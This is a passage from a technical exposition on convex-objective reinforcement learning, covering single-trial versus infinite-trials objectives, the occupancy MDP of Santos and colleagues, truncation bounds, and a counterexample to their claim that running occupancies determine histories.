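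The drawback is the exponential number of histories. Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, and connects it to controlling a process that the agent observes only partly. They use partial observation because a Markov policy is like an agent that sees only the last state of the extended MDP.

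This proof has a gap. It converts the best history-dependent policy into a Markov policy by averaging its actions over histories, and assumes that the result is the best Markov policy. This can fail if we extend the room example so that the agent starts in a random room and then enters two more rooms, passing through the middle each time. An optimal policy with memory alternates between the rooms. Averaged over the two starting rooms, alternating becomes a fair coin toss at each visit to the middle, so the agent enters the same room all three times in a quarter of runs. This never happens under the Markov policy that goes left first and then right. Santos and colleagues later proved directly, by reduction from the subset-sum problem, that discounted single-trial problems are hard, so the hardness result does not depend on this step alone.

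Mutti and colleagues also suggest ways to shorten the agent's memory. The agent could remember only its last few states. A window of two is enough in the three-state version of the two rooms, but in River Swim any window shorter than the episode loses some entropy. The agent could instead keep a vector z with one entry per state, multiplying z by a number λ between 0 and 1 at every step before adding 1 to the entry of the current state. This is already a discounted visit count, but it gives older visits less weight, whereas the running occupancy gives the earliest visits the most weight. Mutti and colleagues did not test these shorter memories or prove that such a vector preserves the optimum.

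### Convex objectives and the error from averaging first

Mutti and colleagues extend the argument from entropy to other convex objectives in their paper on convex reinforcement learning. They start from Jensen's inequality, F_∞(π) ≤ F_1(π). This inequality alone does not show that averaging first leads to the wrong policy, because the ranking of policies would not change if the difference between the two sides were the same for all of them.

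The inequality does limit how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong objective. Let π_∞ be a policy with the lowest infinite-trials cost and π_1 one with the lowest single-trial cost. Then

F_∞(π_∞) ≤ F_∞(π_1) ≤ F_1(π_1) ≤ F_1(π_∞).

The first step holds because π_∞ is optimal for F_∞, the second by Jensen's inequality, and the third because π_1 is optimal for F_1. The loss from using π_∞ on one trajectory is F_1(π_∞) − F_1(π_1), so it is at most F_1(π_∞) − F_∞(π_∞). We can calculate this bound without knowing π_1. If π_∞ produces nearly the same visit frequencies on every run, the bound is small, and there is little reason to look for a better policy.

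Mutti and colleagues derive a different bound, which does not require evaluating any policy. They consider n trials, with f applied to the average of the n empirical frequencies, and assume that f is Lipschitz with constant L. This means that f changes by at most L times the sum of the absolute changes in the frequencies. With confidence 1−δ, the loss from optimising the infinite-trials objective is then at most

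4LT √( 2|S| log(4T/δ) / n ),

where |S| is the number of states. Ignoring the logarithm, this is of order LT√(|S|/n), so the loss vanishes as the number of trials grows.

For a single trial, the bound is too loose to be useful. With three states, six steps and 95% confidence, it is about 146L, but f cannot vary by more than 2L because the absolute differences between two frequency vectors add up to at most 2. In this example, the bound falls below 2L only after more than 5,000 trials. An upper bound also cannot prove that a loss occurs, so evidence that the loss matters in practice has to come from examples.

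Three experiments, with one trial per evaluation and 1,000 runs, each compare the best single-trial policy, computed by dynamic programming on the extended MDP, with the best infinite-trials policy.

| Task | Objective | Steps | Single-trial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Entropy of the visit frequencies over three states | 6 | Visits all states equally often in every run |
| Investment | Average return in the worst 40% of outcomes | 5 | Adapts its choice of assets to past results |
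| Imitation | Divergence from an expert's frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3 | 12 | Matches the expert exactly in every run |

In all three tasks, the infinite-trials policy produced suboptimal trajectories with positive probability and did worse on average. We can get a sense of the scale from a simplified version of the imitation task, in which an agent moves freely between the two states and chooses each of its 12 visits independently with the expert's probabilities. Its average frequencies would match the expert's, but only about 24% of runs would have the exact split of four and eight visits.

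The investment task fits the single-trial form less neatly than the others because the average of the worst 40% of returns depends on the distribution of returns over many runs, so it isn't a function of the visit frequencies in one run. Bäuerle and Ott's method would put the task in this form by adding a threshold and searching over its values.

### Infinite horizons and the number of trials

These results all concern episodes of fixed length, and Mutti and colleagues expected the difference between the two objectives to fade over an infinite horizon. The intuition is that one very long run might visit each state about as often as the average over many runs. In their work on the number of trials, Santos and colleagues showed that whether the difference fades depends on how the objective weighs time.

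With discounting, the difference generally remains however long the trajectory is, because the first step always has weight 1−γ and chance events early in the run never average out. Suppose γ = 0.9, and an agent moves from s_0 to either s_1 or s_2 with equal probability and stays there. The objective, to be minimized, is the sum of the squared state occupancies. Each trajectory has occupancies of 0.1 for s_0 and 0.9 for one of the other states, which gives 0.82. The expected occupancies are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the infinite-trials objective is 0.415, about half the value for any single run.

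To measure how the difference shrinks with more trials, let F_K(π) be the expected value of f when we apply it to the average of K independent empirical occupancies. Santos and colleagues assume that f is strongly convex with constant c, which means that f lies above each of its tangents by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. They prove that

F_K(π) − F_∞(π) ≥ (c / 2K) Σ_{s,a} Var[ d̂(s,a) ],

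where d̂ is the empirical occupancy of one trajectory. The variance of an average of K independent vectors is 1/K times the variance of one of them, which explains the factor 1/K.

For the squared distance to a demonstrator, c is 2 and the inequality becomes an equality. We can check this on the coin-tossing agent from the first section, whose occupancy of action a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This distribution has variance 1/12, and there are two actions, so the difference for one trial is 1/6, as calculated there. With ten trials it falls to 1/60.

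They also prove an upper bound for trajectories of length H. With probability at least 1−δ, the score f that one actually observes on K trajectories differs from F_∞(π) by at most

L ( √( 2|S||A| log(2H/δ) / K ) + 2γ^H ).

The first term shrinks like 1/√K rather than 1/K because it concerns the score of one batch of trajectories, which fluctuates around the expected score. The second term accounts for cutting the trajectories off, and vanishes quickly as H grows. Longer trajectories don't reduce the first term, so they can't replace additional trials. Like the bound of Mutti and colleagues, this one is too loose to be informative for a single trajectory.

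If the objective instead uses long-run averages, the occupancy of a pair is the share of time the agent spends on it over an infinite run. The start of the run then has no weight, and agreement between the two objectives depends on whether the agent can get permanently stuck in different parts of the environment. Santos and colleagues call an environment unichain if every deterministic stationary policy eventually leads into one fixed set of states, within which the agent keeps returning to every state. In a unichain environment, every run of a stationary policy has the same long-run frequencies with probability one, so the two objectives agree for every stationary policy if f is continuous and bounded.

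If the agent can get stuck in different parts of the environment, the objectives can differ even over infinitely long runs. In the example where the agent stays in s_1 or s_2 forever, the long-run cost is 1 on each trajectory, but the cost of the average frequencies is 1/2. In simulations with 100 random seeds, Santos and colleagues added a small chance of moving from any state to any other, so that the agent could not get stuck. The difference then disappeared for long-run averages in all three test environments, but remained with discounting.

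They trace the distinction between functions of average and actual long-run frequencies to a 1970 book by Derman, who noted it without giving examples. Their results concern evaluating fixed policies. They expected the difference to also affect which policy is optimal, but left this for later work.

### Three states over an infinite horizon

The later single-trial paper by Santos and colleagues settles this with a three-state example. The agent starts in s_1 or s_2 with equal probability. From either state it always moves to s_0, where it chooses whether to go to s_1 or s_2. It is therefore in s_1 or s_2 at even steps, starting from step 0, and in s_0 at odd steps. The agent minimizes f(d) = d(s_1)² + d(s_2)², so it should split its visits between s_1 and s_2 as evenly as possible.

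The side states together always have occupancy (1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1+γ). If D is the difference d(s_1) − d(s_2), we can rewrite the cost as

f(d) = 1 / (2(1+γ)²) + D²/2.

The agent has no influence on the first term, which is 0.1385 for γ = 0.9. To calculate the second, let x_k be +1 if the agent's k-th visit to a side state, counting from zero, is to s_1, and −1 if it is to s_2. Then

D = (1−γ)(x_0 + γ² x_1 + γ⁴ x_2 + …).

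A stationary policy chooses s_1 with the same probability p every time. The infinite-trials objective depends only on the mean of D, which is zero for a fair coin (p = 1/2), so the fair coin is optimal, with a cost of 0.1385. On one trajectory, the cost depends on the mean of D². The fair coin is still the best stationary choice, because a biased coin makes later visits tend toward the same state. For the fair coin, the mean of D² is (1−γ)²/(1−γ⁴), or about 0.0291, and the expected cost is 0.1530. The paper proves its result with a simpler lower bound of about 0.149 for all stationary policies.

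A time-dependent policy can do better by scheduling visits that cancel out. The one in the paper alternates between s_2 and s_1, beginning with s_2 regardless of where the agent started, and has an objective value of 0.1445. It cannot offset the starting state, because a Markov policy's action in s_0 cannot depend on where the agent started. This makes x_0 independent of all later visits, so the mean of D² is at least (1−γ)², and no Markov policy can achieve an objective value below 0.1435.

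An agent with memory can take its starting state into account. Under the paper's history-dependent policy, the agent alternates between s_1 and s_2, beginning with whichever state it starts in. The size of D is then (1−γ)/(1+γ²) on every trajectory, and the cost is 0.1400, which is below the limit for Markov policies. The same holds for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, because (1−γ)/(1+γ²) is then smaller than 1−γ.

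Alternating isn't optimal, however, because early visits weigh more than late ones, so the starting state keeps its lead. A better rule is to always go to the side state with the smaller discounted count so far. Suppose the agent starts in s_1, giving it a lead of 1. A visit to s_2 with weight 0.81 reduces the lead to 0.19, and another with weight 0.656 puts s_2 ahead by 0.466. The agent then returns to s_1 with weight 0.531, putting s_1 ahead by 0.065.

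If γ² is at least 1/2, this rule makes the lead vanish in the limit, because the lead never exceeds the total weight of the visits still to come. If the lead is larger than the weight w of the next visit, that visit reduces both the lead and the remaining total by w. If the lead is smaller, the new lead is at most w, and the visits after that one weigh at least w in total. As the remaining weight goes to zero, so does the lead, and the cost is exactly 0.1385 on every trajectory, the lowest possible value. A time-dependent policy can reach the Markov limit of 0.1435 with the same rule if it leaves the starting state out of its counts.

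| Policy (γ = 0.9) | Single-trial cost | Infinite-trials cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, the best stationary policy | 0.1530 | 0.1385 |
| Fixed alternation, ignoring the start | 0.1445 | 0.1395 |
| Best time-dependent policy | 0.1435 | 0.1385 |
| Alternation from the starting state | 0.1400 | 0.1385 |
| Smaller discounted count first | 0.1385 | 0.1385 |

The fair coin and the best policy with memory score equally under the infinite-trials objective, but the coin does about 10% worse on a single trajectory. The loss of 0.0145 equals the bound from Jensen's inequality, so that bound cannot be improved in general. The loss shrinks as γ approaches 1 because each visit then matters less. At γ = 0.99, the fair coin does only about 1% worse than the optimum.

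To follow the best rule, the agent only needs to know which of the two discounted counts is smaller, not its full history.

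## The 2025 reduction: the running occupancy as part of the state

In the three-state example, the agent only needs to know which discounted count is smaller to make each choice, but it can't keep this one bit up to date without knowing more. If s_1 has the larger count and the agent visits s_2, which count is larger afterward depends on how big the difference was, so the agent has to store the counts or at least the difference between them.

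Santos and colleagues store all the discounted counts in the state and call the resulting model the occupancy MDP. They posted the construction in 2025, and it appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### Building the occupancy MDP

The construction takes as input the original problem's states, actions and transition probabilities, a discount factor γ, a truncation horizon H and the function f.

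1. An augmented state is a pair (s, o), where s is the world state and o is a vector with one entry for each state-action pair.
2. The process starts in (s_0, 0). The environment draws s_0 from p_0 as before, and all entries of o are zero.
3. When the agent takes action a in (s, o) at step t, the environment draws s' from P(· | s, a), and o becomes o' = o + γ^t e_{s,a}, which adds γ^t to the entry for (s,a).
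4. The agent pays nothing until it has taken H actions. It then pays f( (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) · o_H ) once.

The factor in the last step rescales the final counts so that they sum to 1, which gives the empirical occupancy of the first H steps. We write d̂_H for this truncated occupancy. The agent therefore pays exactly f(d̂_H) on each trajectory, and its expected cost is the truncated single-trial objective

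F_{1,H}(π) = E[ f(d̂_H) ].

The discount appears only in the update of o. The occupancy MDP itself is an undiscounted problem with a fixed number of steps.

The agent does not have to store the step number, because it can work it out from o. After t steps, the entries of o sum to

|o| = 1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1) = (1−γ^t)/(1−γ),

which grows with every step. Solving for γ^t gives the weight of the next visit, γ^t = 1 − (1−γ)|o|. If γ = 0.9 and the entries sum to 1.9, for example, the next visit has weight 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, so the agent has taken two steps. A stationary policy on augmented states can thus do everything that a time-dependent one can.

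In the extended MDP of Mutti and colleagues, the state is a list that grows at every step. The running occupancy is a vector of fixed length, and each step changes only one entry. Santos and colleagues consider it more practical, although they note that the vector may still be too large in problems with many states and actions.

### The Bellman equations

Let V_t(s,o) be the lowest expected final cost that the agent can still achieve from (s,o) at step t. After the last action there is nothing left to decide, so

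V_H(s,o) = f( (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) · o ).

For earlier steps, we work backwards with

V_t(s,o) = min_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s', o + γ^t e_{s,a}).

This is the recursion for accumulated cost, with a vector in place of the single total. To evaluate a given policy instead of finding the best one, we replace the minimum with an average over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

We can solve the three-state process by hand if we cut it off at H = 3. The agent starts in s_1 or s_2 with equal probability, moves to s_0, and then chooses s_1 or s_2 for its last counted visit. With γ = 0.9, the three visits have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which sum to 2.71. The cost is d(s_1)² + d(s_2)². This depends only on states, so we can sum the entries of o over the actions in each state.

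The table shows the calculation for a start in s_1. The entries of o are in the order s_0, s_1, s_2.

| Step | World state | Running occupancy o | Lowest expected final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | any | (0.9, 1.81, 0) | 1.81²/2.71² = 0.4461 |
| 3 | any | (0.9, 1, 0.81) | (1² + 0.81²)/2.71² = 0.2255 |
| 2 | s_1 | (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.4461 |
| 2 | s_2 | (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.2255 |
| 1 | s_0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2255, by going to s_2 |
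| 0 | s_1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.2255 |

If the agent starts in s_2, the same calculation applies with s_1 and s_2 exchanged. The running occupancy at step 1 is then (0, 0, 1), and the agent goes to s_1. The optimal cost is therefore 0.2255 from either start.

Under any Markov policy, the agent returns to its starting state in half of all runs, so its expected cost is (0.2255 + 0.4461)/2 = 0.3358, about 49% more than when it can see o.

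### The equivalence theorem

Santos and colleagues prove that solving the occupancy MDP solves the original truncated problem. Let J_O(π_O) be the expected final cost of a policy π_O in the occupancy MDP and J_O* the lowest attainable one. If π is the corresponding history-dependent policy in the original problem, their theorem states that

F_{1,H}(π) − min_{π'} F_{1,H}(π') = J_O(π_O) − J_O*,

where π' ranges over all history-dependent policies. A policy within ε of the optimum in one problem is therefore within ε of the optimum in the other.

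One half of the proof is straightforward. Given a policy π_O on augmented states, the agent can run it in the original problem by updating o at each step. Since o changes deterministically, corresponding trajectories in the two problems have the same probability and the same final cost, so the expected costs are equal.

The other half starts from a history-dependent policy π and looks for a policy π_O on augmented states with the same cost. Santos and colleagues rely on a one-to-one correspondence between histories and augmented states, so that π_O can do in each augmented state what π does after the only history that leads there, but this correspondence fails for some discount factors. If two histories lead to the same augmented state and π acts differently after them, no policy on augmented states can copy π exactly.

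The theorem remains true in these cases, but it needs a different proof.

### Why the agent can forget the rest

For a history h that ends in state s at step t, let C_t(h) be the lowest expected final cost that any history-dependent policy can achieve from then on. Let o(h) be the running occupancy of h. We want to show that

C_t(h) = V_t(s, o(h)),

which means that two histories with the same world state and running occupancy have the same prospects.

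At step H the claim holds because the final cost is f( (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) · o(h) ), whatever else happened in h.

Now suppose the claim holds at step t+1. If the agent takes action a after h, its history becomes h followed by a and s', and its running occupancy becomes o(h) + γ^t e_{s,a}. The best it can do from h is therefore

C_t(h) = min_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) C_{t+1}(h, a, s')
= min_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s', o(h) + γ^t e_{s,a})
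= V_t(s, o(h)).

The first line is the Bellman equation of the extended MDP, whose state is the full history. The second uses the assumption about step t+1, and the third is the Bellman equation of the occupancy MDP. By induction, the claim holds at every step.

Applied at step 0, this shows that the two problems have the same optimal value. The proof also shows that an action that attains the minimum for (s, o(h)) is optimal after every history h, including those that the agent reaches only through earlier mistakes.

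The proof allows different histories to lead to the same augmented state, and it shows that the agent loses nothing by treating those histories alike.

The proof also does not need discounting. For γ = 1, the factor (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) becomes its limit 1/H, the entries of o are ordinary visit counts, and their sum is the number of steps so far. Santos and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether similar results hold without discounting, since their proof relies on γ being less than 1. The induction shows that the result about the optimal value still holds when γ = 1. For the episodes of fixed length that Mutti and colleagues studied, the agent can therefore replace its full history with its current state and visit counts.

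When the objective is the expected value of a function of the occupancy, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the world state s and the running occupancy o. The pair (s, o) is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it retains everything about the past that matters for the best decision. In their later paper on risk aversion, Santos and colleagues use that term for the summaries in earlier reductions, such as that of Bäuerle and Ott, but say that the states of the occupancy MDP correspond to histories instead. They consider this necessary because optimal policies may depend on the history in arbitrary ways.

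### Conditions for other summaries

The induction uses three properties:

- **Updating:** the agent can compute the new summary from the old one, the current state, the action and the next state.
- **Prediction:** once we know the current state, the summary and the action, the rest of the past does not change the probabilities of the next state.
- **Cost:** the final cost depends only on the final state and the final summary.

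Any summary with these properties could replace o. (If individual steps have costs, each cost must also depend only on the augmented state and the action.) In an ordinary MDP, the second property always holds because the agent observes the world state.

Similar conditions appear in research on partially observable problems, in which the agent sees only signals about the state and has to summarise its past observations. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a sufficient information state, which can replace the complete history in the Bellman equations. The standard example is the belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world.

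*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) requires a summary of the past to be sufficient for evaluating performance and for predicting its next value. The second requirement can be hard to check directly. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023), which treats a setting without probabilities, replaces it with two stronger conditions that are easier to verify. The agent must be able to update the summary step by step, and the summary must predict the next observation as well as the full past does.

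The single bit that records which side state is ahead fails the updating condition. The decaying visit count that Mutti and colleagues suggested, in which the agent multiplies all counts by λ before adding 1 for each new visit, can fail the cost condition. Suppose λ = (√5−1)/2 ≈ 0.618, so that λ + λ² = 1. The visits x, x, y then give a count of λ² + λ = 1 for x and 1 for y, and the visits y, y, x give the same counts. The agent spends two thirds of its time in x in the first trajectory and one third in the second, so an objective that favours x gives them different costs, but the agent cannot distinguish them by these counts.

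Some summaries smaller than o meet the conditions. In the three-state process, the cost depends only on the final difference between the counts for s_1 and s_2. The agent can update this difference if it also knows the step number, so the difference and the step number can replace the whole vector. The advantage of o is that it works for every function of the occupancy.

### Matching every policy

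The backward induction shows that the best policies are equally good in the two problems. We can show that the occupancy MDP also preserves the values of all other policies by using Lepel and Barakat's averaging argument with the running occupancy in place of the accumulated reward.

Let π be any history-dependent policy, and define a policy on augmented states by

π̄_t(a | s, o) = P_π(a_t = a | s_t = s, o_t = o).

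At (s,o) and step t, π̄ takes each action as often as π does on average over the histories that lead there. The same induction as for accumulated rewards applies, because the next running occupancy depends only on s, o, a and t. The final running occupancy therefore has the same distribution under both policies, and so does the final cost.

One example is a process with one state, two actions a and b, three steps and no discounting. A policy π chooses each of its first two actions by a fair coin toss. If they are the same, its third action is the other one, and if they differ, it repeats the first. It therefore produces the sequences aab, bba, aba and bab, each with probability 1/4.

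The histories ab and ba have the same visit counts, one for each action. After ab, π takes a, and after ba it takes b, so π̄ takes each action with probability 1/2 after either history. π̄ therefore produces some sequences that π never does, such as abb, which has probability 1/8. But under both policies, the agent takes a twice and b once in half of all runs, and a once and b twice in the other half. Every function of the visit counts therefore has the same distribution under both policies.

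This fills the gap in the equivalence theorem. Every history-dependent policy has a counterpart on augmented states with the same expected cost, although the counterpart may act differently after particular histories. Conversely, every policy on augmented states is a history-dependent policy.

The averaging argument preserves the entire distribution of the final cost, so it also applies to objectives other than the mean. In their risk-averse version, Santos and colleagues prove that corresponding policies have equally distributed final costs, and conclude that the two problems are equivalent for any risk measure. Their proof again uses the one-to-one correspondence. The averaging argument gives the same equivalence without that correspondence, provided that the risk measure depends only on the distribution of the cost.

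As in the extended MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on (s, o) minimises the expected cost. For some other objectives that depend on the distribution of the cost, the best policy may have to randomise, as Lepel and Barakat showed for distorted probabilities.

### Charging the cost earlier

Santos and colleagues point out that the occupancy MDP is hard to solve partly because all costs before the last step are zero. The technique that Nägele and colleagues used for other objectives, which charges the agent for each change in the objective, also works here. Let

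φ(o) = f(o/|o|) for o ≠ 0, and φ(0) = 0,

and charge φ(o') − φ(o) at each step. The charges again sum to the final cost, φ(o_H) = f(d̂_H), so the two cost schemes give every policy the same expected total.

In the three-state example, an agent that starts in s_1 receives a charge of 1 at the first step, since all its visits so far are to one side state. Visiting s_0 next lowers the objective to 1/1.9² = 0.277, a charge of −0.723. If the agent then visits s_2, the objective falls to 0.2255, a charge of −0.0515. Returning to s_1 instead would give a charge of 0.169. The early charges indicate how the trajectory is going, but the best action also depends on future charges.

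### Cutting off an infinite trajectory

The original single-trial objective scores an infinite trajectory, but the occupancy MDP stops after H steps because backward induction has to start from a last step. The running occupancy is sufficient memory over an infinite horizon too. The averaging argument shows that π and π̄ have the same distribution over running occupancies at every step. As the number of steps grows, (1−γ)o converges to the empirical occupancy d̂ of the infinite trajectory, so d̂ also has the same distribution under both policies.

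To bound the error from truncation, we split the infinite trajectory at step H. The first H steps carry a share 1−γ^H of the total weight, and the remaining steps carry a share γ^H. If d̂_tail is the empirical occupancy of the trajectory from step H onwards, with discounting restarted there, then

d̂ = (1−γ^H) d̂_H + γ^H d̂_tail,

and therefore

d̂ − d̂_H = γ^H (d̂_tail − d̂_H).

The absolute differences between two occupancies add up to at most 2, so those between d̂ and d̂_H add up to at most 2γ^H. If f is Lipschitz with constant L, f(d̂) and f(d̂_H) therefore differ by at most 2Lγ^H on every trajectory. Taking expectations gives

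|F_1(π) − F_{1,H}(π)| ≤ 2Lγ^H

for every policy π.

We now compare the optimality gaps, which measure how much worse a policy is than the best one. Let Gap(π) be the gap for the infinite trajectory and Gap_H(π) the gap for the truncated objective. Since truncation changes the cost of every policy by at most 2Lγ^H, it also changes the lowest attainable cost by at most that amount. Therefore

Gap(π) = F_1(π) − min F_1
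≤ ( F_{1,H}(π) + 2Lγ^H ) − ( min F_{1,H} − 2Lγ^H )
= Gap_H(π) + 4Lγ^H.

If the agent is optimal for the first H steps, it is within 4Lγ^H of the optimum over the infinite trajectory, no matter what it does afterwards.

Santos and colleagues give the weaker bound Gap_H(π) + 8Lγ^H. They compare π with the best policy for the truncated objective and count some truncation errors twice. One of their lemmas gives 4Lγ^H for that best policy. Comparing the two minima directly shows that the smaller constant holds for every policy.

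The constant L depends on the objective. For an ordinary cost, it can be the largest absolute cost of any pair. For the worst of several costs, it can be the largest absolute entry in any of the cost vectors. For imitation, Santos and colleagues use L = 4, but L = 2 is enough. To see this, write the change in the squared distance as

‖d_1 − d_β‖² − ‖d_2 − d_β‖² = Σ (d_1 − d_2)(d_1 + d_2 − 2d_β),

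where the sum runs over all pairs. Each value of the second factor lies between −2 and 2.

The table shows how many steps the two versions of the bound require for the truncation to add at most 0.01 to the gap in an imitation problem with L = 2.

| Discount factor | Steps with 4Lγ^H | Steps with 8Lγ^H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64 | 71 |
| 0.99 | 666 | 735 |

The required horizon grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, but roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1. Halving the constant shortens the horizon by log 2 / log(1/γ) steps, which is about 7 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

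Santos and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and horizons of 100 or 200 steps in their experiments on the expected cost. Even at 100 steps, truncation adds at most about 0.0001L to the gap for an objective with Lipschitz constant L, so it hardly matters.

The same argument works for a risk measure if raising every outcome never lowers the risk and adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk. The entropic risk measure that Santos and colleagues use in their risk-averse version meets both conditions. It equals (1/β) log E[exp(β · cost)], and a larger β makes the agent more averse to bad outcomes. Santos and colleagues again state the bound with 8Lγ^H, but 4Lγ^H again suffices.

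The risk-averse experiments use much shorter horizons relative to the discount. For three of the four tasks in small environments, γ = 0.9 and H = 20, so the extra gap is at most 0.49L. The fourth task, which has several cost functions, uses γ = 0.99 with the same horizon, so the bound is 3.3L. In one of the grid environments, γ = 0.99 and H = 40, so the bound is 2.7L. These last two bounds provide no information, because f can never vary by more than 2L. The experiments score truncated trajectories, so their results are valid for the truncated objective, but the bound doesn't establish that the same policies are nearly optimal over an infinite horizon.

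### Entropy is an exception

The truncation bound does not directly cover exploring evenly, one of the main applications, because negative entropy is not Lipschitz. The slope of x log x is log x + 1, which goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero. Santos and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every entry of the occupancy is at least some ε > 0, which gives L = |log ε + 1|. But any pair the agent has not visited has an empirical occupancy of zero, so if there are more than H pairs, at least one entry of d̂_H is always zero and the assumption cannot hold.

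A simple trajectory shows that no constant L works. Suppose the agent repeats one pair for the first H steps and then switches to another pair for good. The truncated occupancy puts all its weight on the first pair and has entropy 0. The full occupancy gives weight 1−γ^H to the first pair and γ^H to the second. Its entropy is h(γ^H), where

h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x)

is the entropy of a biased coin. For small x, h(x) is about x(log(1/x) + 1). The entropy therefore changes by about γ^H (H log(1/γ) + 1), while the absolute changes in the occupancy add up to only 2γ^H. With γ = 0.9, the ratio between the two is about 5.8 for H = 100 and 11 for H = 200, and it keeps growing with H.

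The truncation error still goes to zero, however, because entropy is continuous. We can measure how close two distributions are by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If two distributions over n outcomes are at most x apart, and x ≤ 1 − 1/n, their entropies differ by at most

x log(n−1) + h(x).

*A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) proves a more general version of this inequality, for the entropy of one variable given another. *Some Problems Concerning Quantum Channels and Entropies* (2023) states the range of distances to which it applies.

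The full and truncated occupancies are at most γ^H apart. If n is the number of state-action pairs and H is large enough that γ^H ≤ 1 − 1/n, truncation changes the negative entropy on every trajectory by at most γ^H log(n−1) + h(γ^H). Comparing the minima as before, we get

Gap(π) ≤ Gap_H(π) + 2 [ γ^H log(n−1) + h(γ^H) ].

The term h(γ^H) makes the extra gap shrink like Hγ^H instead of γ^H, which is only slightly slower. With 100 pairs, γ = 0.9 and natural logarithms, 75 steps bring the extra gap below 0.01 and 100 steps bring it below 0.001, while the entropy can range from 0 to 4.6. The horizons of 100 or more steps that Santos and colleagues chose for exploration with γ = 0.9 are therefore long enough, even though their proof doesn't cover this objective.

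The split at step H also shows directly why the error is small. The full occupancy is a mixture of d̂_H and d̂_tail, with weights 1−γ^H and γ^H. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the two entropies, and exceeds it by at most h(γ^H), the entropy of choosing between the two parts. Since each entropy is at most log n, truncation changes the entropy by at most γ^H log n + h(γ^H). This is almost the same bound, and it holds for every H.

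### Objectives that depend on order

The occupancy MDP covers an objective on truncated trajectories exactly when all trajectories with the same final running occupancy o_H have the same cost. We can then write the cost as a function f(o_H). If two trajectories have the same o_H but different costs, no such f can reproduce the objective.

Undiscounted visit counts can't express most objectives that depend on the order of events. If an agent should take action a before action b, it has to distinguish the sequence ab from ba, but both give a count of 1 for each action. With γ = 0.9, the running occupancies for a and b are (1, 0.9) after ab and (0.9, 1) after ba. These reveal the order to the agent, so a suitable f can assign cost 0 to ab and cost 1 to ba.

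Such an f must change sharply between similar occupancies. After rescaling, the two occupancies are about (0.526, 0.474) and (0.474, 0.526), and their absolute differences add up to 0.105. The cost changes by 1 between them, so L must be at least 9.5. For γ = 0.99, it must be at least 99.5. The truncation bound weakens correspondingly, and a small error in the stored counts could change the cost completely.

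It is usually better to store the order separately. In the example, the agent could add to its state a label that records which action it took first. It can update the label at every step, and the final cost can then depend on both the label and the running occupancy. The augmented state (s, o, label) satisfies all three conditions, so the same backward induction applies, with or without discounting.

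## When the running occupancy determines the whole history

Santos and colleagues base their equivalence theorem on the stronger claim that no two histories lead to the same augmented state. If this were true, an agent could work out everything it has done so far, in order, from only its current state and running occupancy. They state the claim for every discount factor between 0 and 1 and repeat it without restriction in the risk-averse version. It holds for the discount factors in their experiments, 0.9 and 0.99, but fails for others.

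### The published proof

Suppose two histories h and h' lead to the same augmented state (s, o). The proof compares them in three steps.

1. Both histories end in s, because s is part of the augmented state.
2. Both contain the same number of actions, l, because the entries of o sum to (1−γ^l)/(1−γ), which is different for every l.
3. Pick any state-action pair. Let c_t be 1 if only h visits the pair at step t, −1 if only h' does, and 0 otherwise. The pair has the same entry in both running occupancies, so

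c_0 + c_1 γ + c_2 γ² + … + c_{l−1} γ^{l−1} = 0.

If this equation forces every c_t to be zero, for every pair, then h and h' are the same history.

To show that the running occupancy determines the whole history, Santos and colleagues write γ^t as e^(λ_t x), with λ_t = t log γ and x = 1, and use a lemma about sums of exponentials. The lemma's proof starts from Σ c_t e^(λ_t x) = 0 and differentiates it l−1 times with respect to x. With the original equation, this gives l linear equations in the l unknowns c_t e^(λ_t x). Their coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible because the λ_t are all different, so the unknowns are all zero.

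The mistake is differentiating both sides of the equation, which is valid only if the equation holds on an interval of x. Here we know only that it holds at x = 1, and the difference between the two sides can be zero there but have a nonzero slope.

The lemma is false at every fixed γ, since the coefficients γ and −1 give γ·1 − 1·γ = 0. A correct proof must therefore use the fact that each c_t is −1, 0 or 1, and for some discount factors even that isn't enough.

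### A collision after three steps

Let γ = (√5−1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This number satisfies 1 = γ + γ². In a process with one state and two actions, a and b, consider two sequences of three actions:

- a, b, b gives o(a) = 1 and o(b) = γ + γ² = 1.
- b, a, a gives o(a) = γ + γ² = 1 and o(b) = 1.

Both histories lead to the same world state and the same running occupancy, (1, 1). We call this a collision. In the notation of the lemma, the function 1 − γ^x − γ^(2x) is zero at x = 1 but has slope 0.67 there, so the differentiated equation doesn't hold.

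Reversing each of these two sequences gives the colliding pair for the decaying visit count in the previous section, because that count gives weight 1 to the latest visit instead of the first.

### The exact condition

The third step of the published proof is sound and gives half of the correct condition. Two different histories that end in the same state must visit different pairs at some step, so at least one c_t is non-zero for one of those pairs. A collision between histories with l actions therefore requires γ to be a root of a non-zero polynomial of degree at most l−1 with every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1.

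Conversely, every such root between 0 and 1 produces a collision in the process with one state and two actions. Given the coefficients c_t, we build two action sequences as follows:

- where c_t = 1, the first sequence has a and the second has b;
- where c_t = −1, the first has b and the second has a;
- where c_t = 0, both have a.

The two entries for a differ by Σ c_t γ^t, which is zero, and the entries for b differ by −Σ c_t γ^t, which is also zero. The sequences differ because some c_t is not zero.

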